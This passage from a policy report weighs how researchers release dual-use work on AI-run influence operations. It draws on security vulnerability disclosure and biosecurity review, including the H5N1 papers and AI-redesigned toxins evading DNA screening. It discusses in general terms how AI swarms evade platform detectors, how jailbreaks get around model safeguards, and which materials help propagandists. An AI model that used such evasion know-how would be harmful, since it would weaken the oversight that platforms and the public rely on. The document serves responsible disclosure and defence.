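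The IO Factory team has published a detailed description of its system but no code. Neither the paper nor Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* links to any code or explains why it is missing. Olejnik and colleagues still say that the system supports reproducible research, and they hope to develop it as "shared research infrastructure". Other teams could build something similar from the paper, which gives the formula for changing opinions and the conditions for moving between the ten phases, but they could not check whether the original program followed that description. If the team withheld the code out of caution, saying so would let readers judge that reason.

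Another option is to share a system's output. *SocialForge* describes a system for training people to face influence operations and comes with an open dataset that the system generated.

### How to judge uplift

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of misuse into three stages:

1. Plausibility: can the system do the harmful task at all? Experts try to make it do so, if only once.
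2. Performance: how well does it do the task? Researchers measure its quality, reliability and cost, and compare it with other methods, including human work.
3. Observed use: do real actors use it this way? Companies monitor their services, and investigators and journalists look for cases.

Goldstein and Sastry designed these stages for general-purpose AI systems, but the stages also help sort the evidence about a research tool. IO Factory passes the first stage on a simulated platform, since its agents completed a whole campaign there. The second stage concerns performance on real people, which is unknown for IO Factory, so a news report that calls it a working propaganda machine goes beyond the evidence.

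Evidence from real operations can show what tools adversaries already have. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined French articles attributed to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. The articles contained leaked prompts, and tests on seven models suggested that the operators had most likely used the Llama 3 family, which anyone can download. Publishing another program that rewrites news as propaganda would add little to what such a group can already do. A lack of such evidence is less informative, as Goldstein and Sastry point out, because influence operators try to stay hidden.

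Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain only if they learn something they would not otherwise have learned and can apply it. The groups that gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it themselves. Suppose 100 groups want to run a swarm. If 30 could build the software unaided and 50 could not operate it even with the code, releasing the code helps the other 20.

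Different published materials help different groups. Code mostly helps less skilled groups, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps groups that can't afford the training, and an original idea helps experts who hadn't thought of it.

Defenders must also be able to act on what they learn. Orlando and colleagues found that operators who knew their teammates tended to re-share the same posts. Publishing that pattern probably favours defenders, because a platform can look for it centrally. Publishing a finding that a certain emotional appeal changes minds is more likely to favour attackers, because a platform cannot ban emotional appeals and the public cannot easily learn to resist one.

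Shevlane and Dafoe add that big platforms are often the defenders most likely to discover such things themselves. The defensive benefit of publishing may therefore go mainly to smaller platforms, journalists and independent researchers.

### Judging each file separately

Nobody has measured the uplift from most of these files, so the ratings below are judgements.

| File | Help to attackers | Value to defenders and replicators | Suitable release |
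|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination code for a simulation | Low to moderate | High | Public, with no link to live platforms |
| General prompts | Low | High | Public |
| Prompts refined to persuade or defeat safeguards | Moderate to high | Moderate | Vetted researchers |
| Invented personas | Low | Moderate | Public |
| Maps of a real audience | High | Low | None |
| Tactic rankings from simulations | Low | Moderate | Public, with their limits |
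| Tactic rankings from tests on people | Moderate to high | High | Decide before the test |
| Models tuned to persuade | High | Moderate | Supervised access |
| Logs of agents' behaviour | Low to moderate | High | Platforms first, then public |
| Campaign messages with measured effects | High | Moderate | Vetted researchers |

**Coordination code.** The USC simulation ran on only two graphics processors and took about an hour per round, or roughly two days for 50 rounds. But *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* lists four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the content and a susceptible audience. Simulation code provides none of them. An operator would still have to obtain accounts, keep them from being linked to each other and connect them to a real platform. Code that does those jobs is much more dangerous,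 and other scientists don't need it to check a simulation.

**Prompts and personas.** In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) found that the design of a persona affected a model's political messages more than the choice of model did. Keeping such personas secret would offer little protection, because he built them from a short template covering ideology, style, tone and stance, which a propagandist could reinvent in minutes. The case for withholding a persona is stronger when it describes a real person. The published USC prompt leaves a blank for each user's name and background, so readers can see how it works without seeing anyone's profile.

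**Audience maps** are the easiest to refuse. The Malaysian operators whom Anthropic exposed profiled every constituency, which suggests that campaigns value such information highly. Scientists can usually check the method on an invented population.

**Tactic rankings.** When the USC agents discussed strategy, they settled on five tactics:

- amplify posts that are doing well;
- keep the message consistent;
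- approach receptive users;
- promote one another;
- repeat shared phrases.

Any experienced operator already knows these, so the list provides almost no uplift. A ranking based on actual changes in opinion could provide more, and it would be almost impossible to restrict to vetted readers, because any one of them could pass it on in a sentence. Researchers who would not want to publish such a ranking should decide that before running the test, or measure something else.

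Few propagandists could afford to gather the data that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply. A team can keep such a model on its own machines, rather than release it, and let visiting researchers send it questions, although the Stable Diffusion leak shows that this arrangement can fail.

**Logs.** Defenders can learn a lot from campaign material. *Propaganda Forensics* used real articles to identify vague, subjective and poorly sourced writing as marks of the campaign. But adversaries can study the same material to avoid detection. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its GPT-2 detector would help them do so. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

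It makes sense to publish the posting times and re-sharing patterns from the logs, since platforms need them to recognise coordination, but to withhold the messages ranked by their effect on opinion. Propagandists could use that ranking to write more persuasive messages.

### Who gets into the restricted tier

Tiers work only if somebody can tell a researcher from a propagandist. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, asks applicants for

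- an institutional affiliation and a verifiable academic or industry email address;
- a short description of the intended research;
- a promise not to pass the data on;
- an acknowledgement of how far repairs have gone.

These conditions keep out casual misusers but are weaker against influence operators, who specialise in false identities. For example, an unwitting employee of the Russian-run think tank in Latin America could have applied in good faith. The conditions might also exclude a freelance journalist or a small civic group in a country under attack.

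Another difficulty is that the team usually decides who can see its restricted files, so a scientist who suspects an error has to ask the people who may have made it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to new AI models, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. A similar board could hold the restricted files from influence research, interview applicants, and let them work on a supervised machine instead of sending them a copy.

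### Whether withholding is futile

The most common objection to this caution is that it achieves nothing, because anyone with an open model and a coding agent can rebuild the tool. Olejnik's 2025 study is some of the best evidence for this. He had four small models that can run on consumer hardware write replies to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political personas. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. He concluded that the remaining obstacle was "integration effort rather than basic capability", and that governments should focus on detecting campaigns instead of restricting models.

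One of the four models graded all the replies, including its own. The replies were short and in English, and the models had no accounts to run or audience to persuade. Building a lasting campaign takes more work. Olejnik writes that IO Factory took months of designing, running and analysing campaigns, though an attacker could skip some of the experiments. Coding agents make the programming much faster. A commercial agent might refuse to build a propaganda machine, but the separate pieces, such as a scheduler, a memory store and a program that drafts posts, look harmless. Australian students also built vote-swaying bots for a competition, which suggests that the basic skills are common.

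For ordinary coordination code, the objection is largely right. Withholding the code might delay a competent group by weeks or a few months, and the delay is shrinking. But coding agents also help less skilled groups operate code that others have written, so they do not simply eliminate the Goldilocks zone. In the example of 100 groups, the number able to build the tool might rise from 30 to 60, while the number unable to use it might fall from 50 to 25. Releasing the code would still help the other 15, which could use it but not build it.

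The case for publishing agent code is also stronger when the code is easy to rebuild. Attackers can use any program that works, so publication helps them less when they could easily write their own. Researchers checking a result still need the original code that produced it.

The objection is much weaker for measurements. A coding agent can write a program for running persuasive conversations, but it can't provide data on how 76,977 British adults responded to them. Somebody has to recruit the participants and pay for the experiment. A government could run its own tests on an unsuspecting public, but many smaller operators only count views. For them, a ranking or a tuned model from a large experiment might be more useful than any code.

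A related excuse is that another team will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every team can justify its release by saying that another team would soon do the same.

### Results that researchers obtained wrongly

The University of Zurich researchers withheld their Reddit results because of objections to how they had obtained them. The findings themselves were not especially dangerous, since earlier experiments had already shown that AI could be persuasive. These two reasons for withholding results call for different responses, though people often confuse them. A team can make a dangerous result safer by removing details or waiting until platforms have prepared, but neither step helps people whom researchers deceived without consent.

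According to The Decoder, the moderators feared that publishing the Zurich study would encourage more such experiments, while the ethics committee thought the findings too important to suppress.

Suppressing an experiment's results does not undo what the users went through, and it may lead someone to deceive another forum to learn the same thing. This argument against suppression is weaker when the results are poor. The Zurich comparison between AI and people had serious flaws, so little was lost by not publishing it. The evidence that Reddit's systems could catch most of the accounts was more useful, and it became public anyway.

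The researchers took their abstract offline, but others continued to cite it. Olejnik's 2025 study cites it as a sign that AI comments can be more persuasive than people's, "especially when personalised". Yet the experiment found no evidence that personalising replies helped. Reviewers could have corrected that impression if the study had been published in full, and no one can now test the claim because the data are unavailable.

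A better arrangement would make the data available without rewarding the researchers with a journal article. They could give the data to an independent archive, with users' names removed and a plain statement of what they did wrong. Users could ask the archive to delete the exchanges they took part in, since some would reasonably object to any further use of their conversations. Before releasing anything, the researchers should consult the moderators, who opposed publication. Even if the researchers only labelled the already public comments by kind of reply and listed which ones earned deltas, other scientists could test whether an invented identity made a reply more persuasive.

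## What security vulnerability disclosure can teach

A team with a dangerous finding can take a middle course between publishing it at once and keeping it private for good. Computer security researchers usually do this through coordinated disclosure.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case has five steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and records how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and gives a date for publication.
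3. The vendor checks the report and writes a fix, called a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details on the stated date, in most cases even if the vendor has done nothing.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they publish the flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. They may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Before publishing, they generally inform anyone they trust who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose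 products don't have the flaw.

Other organisations set different deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a schedule for shortening the deadlines set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors more time but warns that this period may no longer apply if they refuse to fix a flaw.

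| Organisation | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| VulnCheck | 120 days |

Anthropic and VulnCheck cut the disclosure period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the new schedule replaced, did the same.

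These deadlines grew out of a long dispute between vendors, who preferred to handle flaws privately, and supporters of full disclosure, who published flaws at once, often with working attack code (an exploit), to force vendors to act. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule on Bugtraq, a mailing list where many supporters of full disclosure published. Government Technology reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but also doubted that any rule could satisfy both camps. CERT/CC still defends its rule against people who want more secrecy because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to coerce the vendor.

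### Whether publication speeds attacks or fixes

Publication seems to make vendors work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that at any given moment a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. The threat of publication may be enough to speed vendors up. By 2020, they were fixing 97.7% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero within 90 days, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*, although nobody knows how many they would have fixed in that time without a deadline.

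Publication also helps attackers. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed less fully. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started earlier and reached a larger share of potential targets, but the total number of attacks was no higher. The effect was stronger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were already busy.

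Attackers often exploit flaws without published code. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) identified 4,183 flaws that attackers had used, among about 76,000 made public between 2009 and 2018, in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*. Only about half of the 4,183 had a published exploit. None of these studies was an experiment, and researchers may write exploits for the flaws that attackers would have chosen anyway, so the effect of releasing code remains uncertain. The evidence suggests that publication affects the timing of attacks more than their number, but a few weeks can matter a great deal before an election.

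AI has since made it less useful to withhold an exploit after a patch is out. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and Silvanovich now assumes that a language model lets them do this almost immediately. Users who have not yet installed the patch are then exposed. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

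### How AI strained disclosure in 2026

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic has an even larger backlog. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

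The May figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled to about 4,460.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the burden that handling vulnerability reports places on software maintainers. The volunteers behind cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports in early 2026 because AI-generated nonsense had overwhelmed them. Only 5% of reports in 2025 were valid, compared with the usual 15%. The reports then improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

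Keeping a flaw secret protects users less if somebody else is likely to discover it, which is a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines even when maintainers are struggling. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in any month. The chance of finding it within three months is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 40%, the three-month chance rises to 78%. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic reports that separate parties are finding the same flaw increasingly often. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes one example, in which two security firms, Calif and Wiz, independently found a critical flaw in the web programming language PHP.

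Vendors warned Silvanovich that short deadlines could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, or to give up on deadlines they could not meet. Their past speed suggests that a 30-day deadline will be hard to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 flaws from 2026 as fixed by early November, and only 19 of the fixes took 30 days or less. Six other flaws were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

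People who red-team influence operations could cause the same overload. An automated swarm might find thousands of slightly different ways past a detector, and a platform's staff could not read a report on each. A team should group these findings into a few patterns with examples. Anthropic also agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project.

### Legal protection for researchers

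In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must also design the work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that prosecutors will ignore most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed. But the policy doesn't affect private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out.

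A team that runs a simulated swarm on its own computers hardly needs this policy, because the team doesn't enter anyone else's system. Researchers who run a covert field test need protection more but would have trouble qualifying for it. The University of Zurich team, for example, was studying how to persuade people, which is hard to describe as testing a computer for a security flaw.

AI companies can also stop researchers without going to court, by suspending their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited most tests of sensitive flaws, and that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. The paper proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical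 safe harbour, which is a promise to also not suspend their accounts.

The second promise matters a lot for influence research, because a researcher asking a model to write propaganda under false names looks just like a propagandist. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would work better against influence operators, because they could easily lie in an appeal.

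AI companies have adopted some vulnerability disclosure practices. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. About two-thirds of those 48 included some kind of safe harbour.

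In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if a third party does. Adoption is voluntary, and according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes. A developer's promise doesn't bind a social media company, so a team testing a model's propaganda against a platform's detector may need permission from both the developer and the platform.

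### Who can fix the flaw

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw and that a deadline will make them do it sooner. These assumptions hold for only some of the weaknesses that influence research uncovers.

A gap in a platform's detector fits the assumption fairly well. The platform owns the detector and can update it centrally, so users don't have to install anything. But updating a detector involves a trade-off that most software patches do not. Suppose a platform has a million real accounts and 1,000 swarm accounts. Retuning the detector would catch 80% of the swarm instead of 20%, but would raise the share of real accounts wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.5%. The change would catch 600 more swarm accounts and wrongly flag 4,000 more real ones. The platform might reasonably decide against it, and if it goes ahead, the swarm's operators can change how their accounts behave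 and try again.

When a model writes propaganda that it should have refused to write, the developer is the one to tell. But many developers don't want such reports. Piao and colleagues found that only three of the 11 companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) accepted reports of them. Google said this was because a complete fix might be infeasible. The developer of an open model can train the next version to refuse, but cannot change the copies that propagandists already have.

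If a team discovers that a certain kind of story makes voters distrust a true report, it has no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. Happe and colleagues describe a similar problem with general-purpose hacking agents. Someone who builds an exploit for one program can warn its maker, but someone who builds an agent that attacks whatever it finds has no particular maker to warn, so they call disclosure "practically infeasible". The persuasion team still has to decide whether to publish at all, and a 90-day delay does not make that decision easier. It could follow CERT/CC's practice of informing people who can contribute to a solution, for example by telling teachers, journalists or election officials who could use the finding to prepare the public.

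Several platforms may also share a flaw, because their detectors look for the same signs. If the team warns only one of them, a swarm can move to another. Companies rarely pass such warnings on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same weakness. Researchers had to fill in a separate form for each company.

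They propose a single form with six required questions. It produces a report that software can read, and the researcher chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive it. They designed the form with CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and several of these organisations have agreed to connect to it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a centre that would route reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything about its Llama 3.3 model. Either system could carry a report about coordinated accounts, but the recipients would need staff who understand influence operations.

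### A timetable before an election

Suppose a team finds, 120 days before a national election, that its simulated swarm evades a platform's detector. The team tested a copy that it had built from the platform's published description, so it does not know whether the live detector has the same gap. No established rule covers this case, but the team could adapt the deadlines used for software:

| Days before the vote | What the team does |
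|---|---|
| 120 | Finds the gap and repeats the test to rule out a fluke |
| 115 | Reports it privately to the platform, with a 45-day deadline |
| 100 | Asks a coordinator for help if the platform has not replied |
| 70 | Publishes a short notice |
| 40 | Publishes how to detect the swarm, if the platform has fixed the gap |
| 30 to 0 | Publishes nothing new, unless a real campaign is using the gap |
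| 30 days after | Publishes the full study, if no other vote is near |

The 45 days come from CERT/CC, and the 15-day wait for a reply comes from Anthropic's new policy. Project Zero's current 90 days would put publication 25 days before the vote, leaving other defenders little time to act. VulnCheck's 120 days would put it five days after the vote, too late for a warning to help in that election.

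The team's report to the platform includes the swarm's posting times and re-sharing patterns, along with an estimate of how many real accounts a better detector would wrongly flag. It leaves out any ranking of messages by persuasiveness. The team should also ask whether the live detector uses signals that the team's copy lacked, such as phone numbers or login devices. If so, the platform may already catch the swarm.

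On the same day, the team posts a hash of its report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes completely if the file is altered. The team can later use it to prove that it had the finding on that date, and posting it doesn't reveal the report's contents. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for its own findings. Project Zero goes further and names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week. Willis (2025) introduced this practice to make the process more open. In influence-operation research, naming the platform that early would tell propagandists which one to try, so the team should wait until its notice.

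If the same swarm also evades copies of other platforms' detectors, the team or the coordinator should warn those platforms too. The team should tell the election authority about a week before the notice, so that the authority can prepare to answer false stories, even though it cannot repair a detector. The team should not brief one political party before the others.

To check the fix, the team can hold back some of its logs and send them once the platform says it has fixed the weakness. The platform runs the new detector on them and reports how many agents it caught and how many real accounts it flagged. This avoids running the swarm on the live platform, which would be a covert field test. A coordinator could watch in case the platform is tempted to exaggerate. If the platform needs more time and has a credible plan, the team can postpone the notice until 40 days before the vote.

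If the platform ignores the report, the team still publishes the notice 70 days before the vote. The notice names the platform, describes in general terms what the detector misses, tells moderators and journalists what to look for, and lists the team's unanswered messages. It should not include the code or settings that let the swarm escape detection. When a software researcher publishes everything, users can at least switch off the faulty program. Most users of a platform can't do anything about its detector, so the extra detail would mostly help attackers.

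The platform may instead reply that the gap isn't real. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when it disagrees with them, and the team should likewise publish the platform's reply. The team should also talk to a lawyer before it sends the report, since a platform that ignores a private message may threaten legal action over a public one.

**If a real campaign starts using the gap**, the team gives the platform seven days at most, even in the last month. Secrecy no longer protects anyone from that campaign, and journalists and other platforms need to know what to look for. Otherwise, staying quiet in that month makes sense because defenders would have little time to use new details, while a propagandist with a coding agent might need only days. Some voters may feel that researchers hid a weakness from them, but the earlier notice will have disclosed its existence.

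If the team found the gap only 40 days before the vote, a 45-day deadline would end after election day. The team should then report the gap just as quickly, tell the election authority at the same time, and publish only after the vote.

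## What biosecurity review can teach

Biologists have long had to deal with discoveries, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, that can't be patched within 90 days as a software flaw might be. They call such work dual-use research because the same results could help the public or harm it, and they have argued for more than two decades about who should review it and when.

### Seven experiments of concern

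Much of this argument goes back to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired its committee. It listed seven kinds of experiment that need extra review. They are experiments that would

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
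- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it evade diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

The list defines experiments by their outcomes instead of by organism, so it covers microbes that nobody previously thought dangerous. Under the report's plan, these experiments would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. Journals would screen papers themselves, without a government censor.

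The report also proposed a national advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board suggested reviewing only research that others could "directly" misapply to threaten health, agriculture or the environment. That would have left out most biology, since almost any finding about a disease might help an attacker eventually. But according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu forced the government to act.

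### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated the virus so that it passed between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that all the mutations already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain.

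Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a different method. His team combined the H5N1 gene for haemagglutinin, the protein a flu virus uses to attach to cells, with other genes from an H1N1 virus. The hybrid spread between ferrets in respiratory droplets but killed none of them, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

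The US government had funded both experiments. It had no general policy for overseeing research that could create a pandemic virus, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Officials therefore asked the NSABB for advice only after Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to report the general conclusion but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the researchers to explain the possible public health benefits and describe their safety measures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, stressed in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the recommendations were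 not binding. NIH added that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012. By then it had seen revised papers, new data that the authors had presented to the World Health Organization, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's main reasons:

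- The revised papers did not appear to show how to make a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals.
- Knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- Withholding the results could damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating.

The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and found it "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his modified virus was probably as dangerous as its parent. They also doubted that the results would help surveillance soon, because natural strains might evolve differently and existing systems could not detect a transmissible strain before it spread.

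Kawaoka told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the researchers had been able to explain how few mutations separated circulating viruses from one that could spread between ferrets. The small number strengthened the case for warning the world, but it also meant an attacker would have less work to do.

The secure system for sharing the details did not exist yet, and the board called the need for one "critical". Without it, redacting the papers would have kept the details from flu researchers as well as attackers, which probably made full publication more attractive. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

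The case suggests that a panel would struggle to measure how much an influence study would help an attacker. The board's 18 voting members had a specific virus to consider, complete manuscripts and a secret briefing, and they still disagreed about whether one paper would help an attacker. A panel judging a new propaganda technique would usually have less evidence.

### What the moratorium achieved

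In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned a voluntary 60-day moratorium but continued it for a year. It mainly gave governments time to write rules before the work resumed, and did not settle whether such viruses should be made at all.

In March 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring closer review of federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce any of seven listed effects. NIH discussed stricter rules for H5N1 with flu researchers from several countries that December and issued them in February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended.

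The H5N1 rules made funding the main point of control, where a refusal can prevent the experiment as well as the paper. If a proposed experiment was likely to make the virus transmissible between mammals, officials above the funding agency had to review it. They could approve it only if it met all seven criteria. For example, there had to be no safer way to answer the question, and the virus had to be able to evolve naturally. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important, because without it scientists could create a threat that would never have existed otherwise.

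In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. HHS, the federal health department, resumed funding in December 2017 under a broader review system. Over the next seven years, only four projects went through it. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth.

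That number looks too low. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Some may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. Unless those problems explain the gap, the system was missing most of the research it was meant to catch.

### American policy since 2024

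In May 2024 the White House merged its separate policies into one, which covered a wider range of research and would take effect a year later. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight, gave the new policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that he found it clearer but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments. Epstein also thought it an improvement in most respects, although it had dropped the No Blue Sky principle.

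On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The deadline passed in September without a replacement, and Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

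The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of pathogens and covers any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes resemble those on the Fink report's list, with additions such as recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project only might produce one of them, a new national review body must first confirm that the ban does not apply. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern" or with certain foreign institutions and individuals.

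Enforcement is stricter on paper. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the ban does not cover private research unless Congress acts, though institutions that also take federal money have some reporting duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law backed laboratory oversight with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers only certain listed agents and toxins.

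Scientists have criticised the new policy as too broad and too vague. The American Society for Microbiology said it would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reported that Lipsitch thought officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording supports his view, because a project with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome is banned, while one that "could potentially" produce the same outcome may go ahead after review, and the policy does not say how to distinguish the two.

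Federal agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The 2025 suspension continues until the review body and the guidance are both in place, so some researchers may have been waiting more than 18 months.

The policy treats work on computers more leniently. Designing a novel pathogen in software is not banned unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, though the rules apply once someone proposes to make the pathogen. As Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also noted, the White House will only monitor how AI is changing the field. By the same logic, a simulated influence campaign would need no approval until researchers wanted to try it on people. But a propagandist can post a message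 as soon as a model has written it, without the laboratory work that a virus design requires before it can do harm.

### Tiered access to AI-designed proteins

A related field, DNA synthesis screening, now has a working example of the secure sharing system that the NSABB wanted in 2012. Companies that synthesize DNA check customers' orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. AI tools can change such a protein's sequence enough that it may pass the screening and still work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examines this weakness and ways to fix it.

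The project began in 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI safety. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, they used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies, whose screening passed nearly all of them. At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

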